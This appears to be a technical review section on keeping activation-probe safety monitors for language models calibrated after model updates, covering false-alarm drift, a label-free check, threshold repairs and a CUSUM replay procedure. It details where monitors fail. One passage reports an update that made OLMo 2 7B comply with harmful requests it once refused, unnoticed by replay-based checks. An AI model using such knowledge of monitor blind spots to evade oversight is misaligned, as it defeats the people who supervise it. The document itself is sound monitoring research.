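Five months earlier, Duan (2026) had judged monitors mainly by AUROC in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan trained linear probes for four targets, such as harmful requests and personal data, on two open models and kept the probes fixed through twelve updates. The test included only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update as an operational failure.

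| Kind of update | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA (the same on a quantised model) | 54% | 14% |

Duan concludes that fine-tuning should trigger a new check of the monitor and that quantisation carries less risk. The study's 2,520 comparisons support this well for the ranking, but whether it holds for a threshold remains open, because Duan does not report the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. The study reports detection at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%, but those figures assume that the threshold has been reset to produce each rate.

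By Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons has a problem. They also tested a rule built from the same criteria in 156 comparisons, covering every layer they had examined in Phase 1. The rule caught 1.9% of the damaging cases.

Operators still need to check the AUROC after an update, because an update can worsen the signal's ranking as well as make the old threshold wrong, and a new threshold can't fix the ranking. Duan's LoRA updates lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.037, about four times as much as Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes did, and nobody has explained the difference.

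### Two numbers that explain most of the change

Shire and Kim found that most of the change in false alarms comes from two properties of the benign scores, their mean and their spread. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and spread on the old model, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ those of the same prompts on the new one. The two-moment model moves and stretches each old score $s$ to match:

$$\tilde s=\mu_1+(s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

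The modelled false-alarm rate is the share of the values $\tilde s$ at or above the old threshold. In Phase 2, the modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of 63 comparisons, a test that Shire and Kim had specified before computing the scores. Many of those updates hardly changed the rate, so they were easy to match. Among the 22 that did change it noticeably, the modelled change was within that factor in 17, compared with 9 when only the mean was adjusted, so the spread matters too. The model explains a change after the fact, because its new mean and spread come from the same prompts whose false alarms it reproduces.

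For a check that an operator can run, they estimate the means and spreads from the stored calibration set and test the result on other prompts. With threshold $\theta$ and the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$,

$$\text{estimated ratio}=\frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\theta-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\theta-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}.$$

The check flags the update if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The stored prompts must already be known to be benign, but the check needs no other labels.

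Suppose benign scores on the old model had a mean of −4.0 and a spread of 1.5, and the threshold is −0.5. After the update, scores on the same prompts have a mean of −3.4 and a spread of 1.8.

1. On the old model, the threshold lies $(-0.5+4.0)/1.5=2.33$ spreads above the mean. The normal distribution puts 0.98% of scores beyond that point.
2. On the new model, it lies $(-0.5+3.4)/1.8=1.61$ spreads above the mean, and 5.4% of scores lie beyond it.
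3. The estimated ratio is 5.4/0.98, or about 5.5, so the check flags the update.

If only the mean had changed, the ratio would have been 2.7.

On one fixed division of the prompts, the check sorted the 156 Phase 1 comparisons as follows:

| | Damaging | Not damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 4 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 42 |

Averaged over all 1,000 divisions, it flagged 91.8% of the damaging cases and cleared 89.8% of the harmless ones. The 156 cases are layers from only nine comparisons, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test for any difference between the old and new score distributions, flagged 96.6% of the damaging cases but cleared only 54.3% of the harmless ones.

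Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the formula, with 93.6% flagged and 88.6% cleared. The formula is more useful when there are few stored prompts. With 200, only about two should exceed a 1% threshold, which is too few for the count to be reliable, and the formula ranked the cases better.

### Four ways to repair the monitor

Shire and Kim tested several repairs on the nine Phase 1 comparisons. The simplest runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and resets the threshold from their scores. The second does the same with fresh benign prompts.

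The third matches quantiles on live traffic. If the old threshold was at the 98th percentile of all scores before the update, the new one is set at the 98th percentile of scores after it. The fourth, realignment, keeps the old threshold. It runs the same prompts through both models, learns a map from the new model's hidden states to the old model's, and applies the old probe to the mapped states.

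| Repair | Data needed | False-alarm rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored benign prompts | the prompts' full text | 0.98 to 1.02 times the target |
| Score fresh benign prompts | new prompts from the same population | 0.96 to 1.02 times the target |
| Match quantiles on live traffic | unlabelled traffic scored by both models | 0.98 to 1.09 times the target, if the share of harmful prompts stays the same |
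| Realign the hidden states | the same prompts run through both models | wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in six or nine of nine comparisons, depending on the map |

Quantile matching fails when the traffic changes at the same time as the model. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the threshold was too high, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%. Contaminated data in the stored reference set can ruin a reset altogether, so operators need to control who can add to the set.

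Realignment restores the ranking. In Duan's tests, it repaired all 111 monitors that needed it, with a monitor counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. In a separate test, retraining a probe on the new model recovered a median of 98% of the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it. But an operator who realigns or retrains still has to set the threshold afterwards.

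Resetting the threshold restores only the false-alarm rate. Before the Mistral update that raised false alarms the most, the detection rate was 40% at a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. After the update, the same threshold gave 79% detection but flagged 15% of benign prompts. Resetting the threshold reduced detection to 35%.

The accuracy in the table is also an average over many resets, and an operator performs one. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1% target, the real rate after a single reset typically misses by about 0.3 percentage points. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for a target rate $p$ and an acceptable relative error $r$:

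$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^2p}.$$

Getting within a quarter of a 1% target (0.75% to 1.25%) takes 6,400 benign cases. A per-conversation target of 5% takes about 1,280 conversations, or 320 if an error of half the target is acceptable.

Berlin, who works on security at Cisco, refits the whole relation between score and false-alarm rate at every release and publishes a converted score on which 0.5 always means a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This would suit a team that sends a reminder at one threshold and ends the conversation at another, because neither threshold would have to change. Berlin tested the method on card-fraud data with a single model, so it has not been shown to remain stable across language-model updates.

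Switching to a different model takes more than resetting the threshold, because hidden states from two models may not have the same length. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) works around this by describing each hidden state by its angles to the hidden states of a few hundred fixed examples. Probes moved between models this way kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC. Detection at a 10% false-alarm rate fell more, and a probe that predicts correct solutions to mathematics problems dropped to near chance on one model. Kulkarni's detectors failed to transfer between model families, and Şenol's threshold failed to transfer from GPT-4o-mini to Llama.

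### A recalibration procedure for per-turn signals

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reset a threshold on a per-turn internal signal after a model update, although suitable signals exist. For example, *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) tracks activation velocity, its term for the cumulative drift of a model's hidden states towards a privacy violation over a conversation. According to Shire and Kim, *NeuroFilter* also advises recalibrating probes after model updates. The following procedure combines the single-prompt results with the baseline and CUSUM methods described earlier.

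1. Before the update, store complete benign conversations, including the system prompt and every reply. Divide them by whole conversation into one group for the baseline, one for the threshold and one for testing. *Extrapolated: the tested resets stored single prompts.*
2. Replay every conversation through the new model, in the format that the new model will use in service, and compute the statistic at each turn. Replaying a few through the old model as well should reproduce the old values. If it doesn't, the replay itself has a fault. *Tested on single prompts.*
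3. Recompute the mean and spread for each turn number from the first group, along with any correction for dependence between turns. *Extrapolated: nobody has measured whether updates shift early and late turns equally.*
4. Reset $k$ to half the smallest shift worth catching, measured in the new spreads. *Extrapolated from CUSUM theory.*
5. Run the CUSUM through the second group, record the highest total in each conversation, and set $h$ by rank. *Extrapolated: the rank rule is sound, but its use on replayed conversations is untested.*
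6. Run the finished monitor on the third group and count the conversations with at least one alarm. With a 5% target and 300 conversations, anything from 8 to 22 is consistent with the target. *Extrapolated: the tested resets measured the rate per prompt.*
7. Run labelled violations through the new model to measure the AUROC and the detection rate. If the AUROC has fallen, realign or retrain the probe and return to step 2. *Tested on single prompts.*

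Resetting $k$ can slow detection. Suppose the shop wants to catch a one-unit drop in the projection on the Assistant Axis. Before the update, the benign spread was also one unit, so $k$ was 0.5. If the update raises the spread to 1.25 units, the same drop is 0.8 spreads and $k$ becomes 0.4. To keep 338 turns between false alarms, $h$ has to rise from 4 to about 4.75, and the average delay grows from 8 turns to 12. The update may also have changed the size of the drop, and the shop needs labelled conversations to find out.

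Step 6 is needed even if a check on single turns has already cleared the update, because a CUSUM is more sensitive to a lasting shift. If the update raises the benign mean by a fifth of a spread at every turn, the false-alarm rate for a single-turn threshold of 2.8 spreads rises from 0.26% to 0.47%. The label-free check would not flag this ratio of 1.8. Assuming independent turns, the same shift cuts the average run length of a CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and $h=4$ from 338 turns to about 100, so false alarms become more than three times as frequent.

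### Replies that the new model didn't write

In a replay, the new model reads conversations in which the old model wrote the assistant's replies. Because the text is fixed, any change in the statistic must come from the model or its input format. In service, however, the new model will write its own replies, and each becomes part of the context for later turns. This difference doesn't affect a statistic computed at the end of the customer's first message, but by turn 15 the replayed context contains fourteen replies that the new model might never have written.

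How much this matters depends on the signal. For the share of attention on the system prompt, a difference in reply length is enough to make the replay baseline wrong. If the new model writes 50 more tokens per turn, the expected share at turn 10 is 0.130, while the replay gives 0.167. The difference is almost four benign spreads, so a baseline from the replay would flag most harmless turns. The length correction described earlier removes this error. Token entropy and log-probabilities are probably the least suitable signals for replay, because a model usually assigns higher probability to its own wording than to another model's.

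The evidence on hidden states is indirect, because the two studies below did not measure false alarms at a fixed threshold. In twelve comparisons by Duan, AUROC fell by 0.082 after an update for probes that read the reply and by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. This suggests that statistics averaged over the reply need more caution. Bakker and Louizos found a smaller effect when they let each model write its own completions for the fixed examples, with AUROC changing by at most 0.027.

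A replay also can't show whether the new model breaks more rules. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a training step after which the model OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Shire and Kim tested the public release of the same kind of step on the same model, and the false-alarm rate on prompts rose by only 5%. If an operator had replayed stored conversations containing the old refusals, the monitor could have seemed to work normally while the new model was giving harmful answers. The labelled violations in step 7 don't fully solve this, because the old model wrote those too.

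One improvement is to keep the stored conversation up to each customer message and have the new model write only the next reply. The statistic then covers the new model's own words, although the earlier replies still come from the old model. Letting the new model continue from its own reply usually doesn't work, because it might ask for a photograph when the next stored customer message answers a question about delivery. A language model could play the customer, but given Kulkarni's experience with synthetic conversations, simulated customers look like a risky source for a threshold.

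The shop could therefore launch with a provisional threshold from the replay and use only mild responses to its alarms, such as a reminder of the refund rule. It could then collect real conversations with the new model, check them for violations, and repeat steps 3 to 6. For a 5% target at 95% confidence, the threshold group alone needs at least 59 of these conversations. If the new baseline differs from the replayed one by more than about a fifth of a spread, the replies or the customers have changed enough to affect a CUSUM, and the shop should use the threshold from the real conversations.
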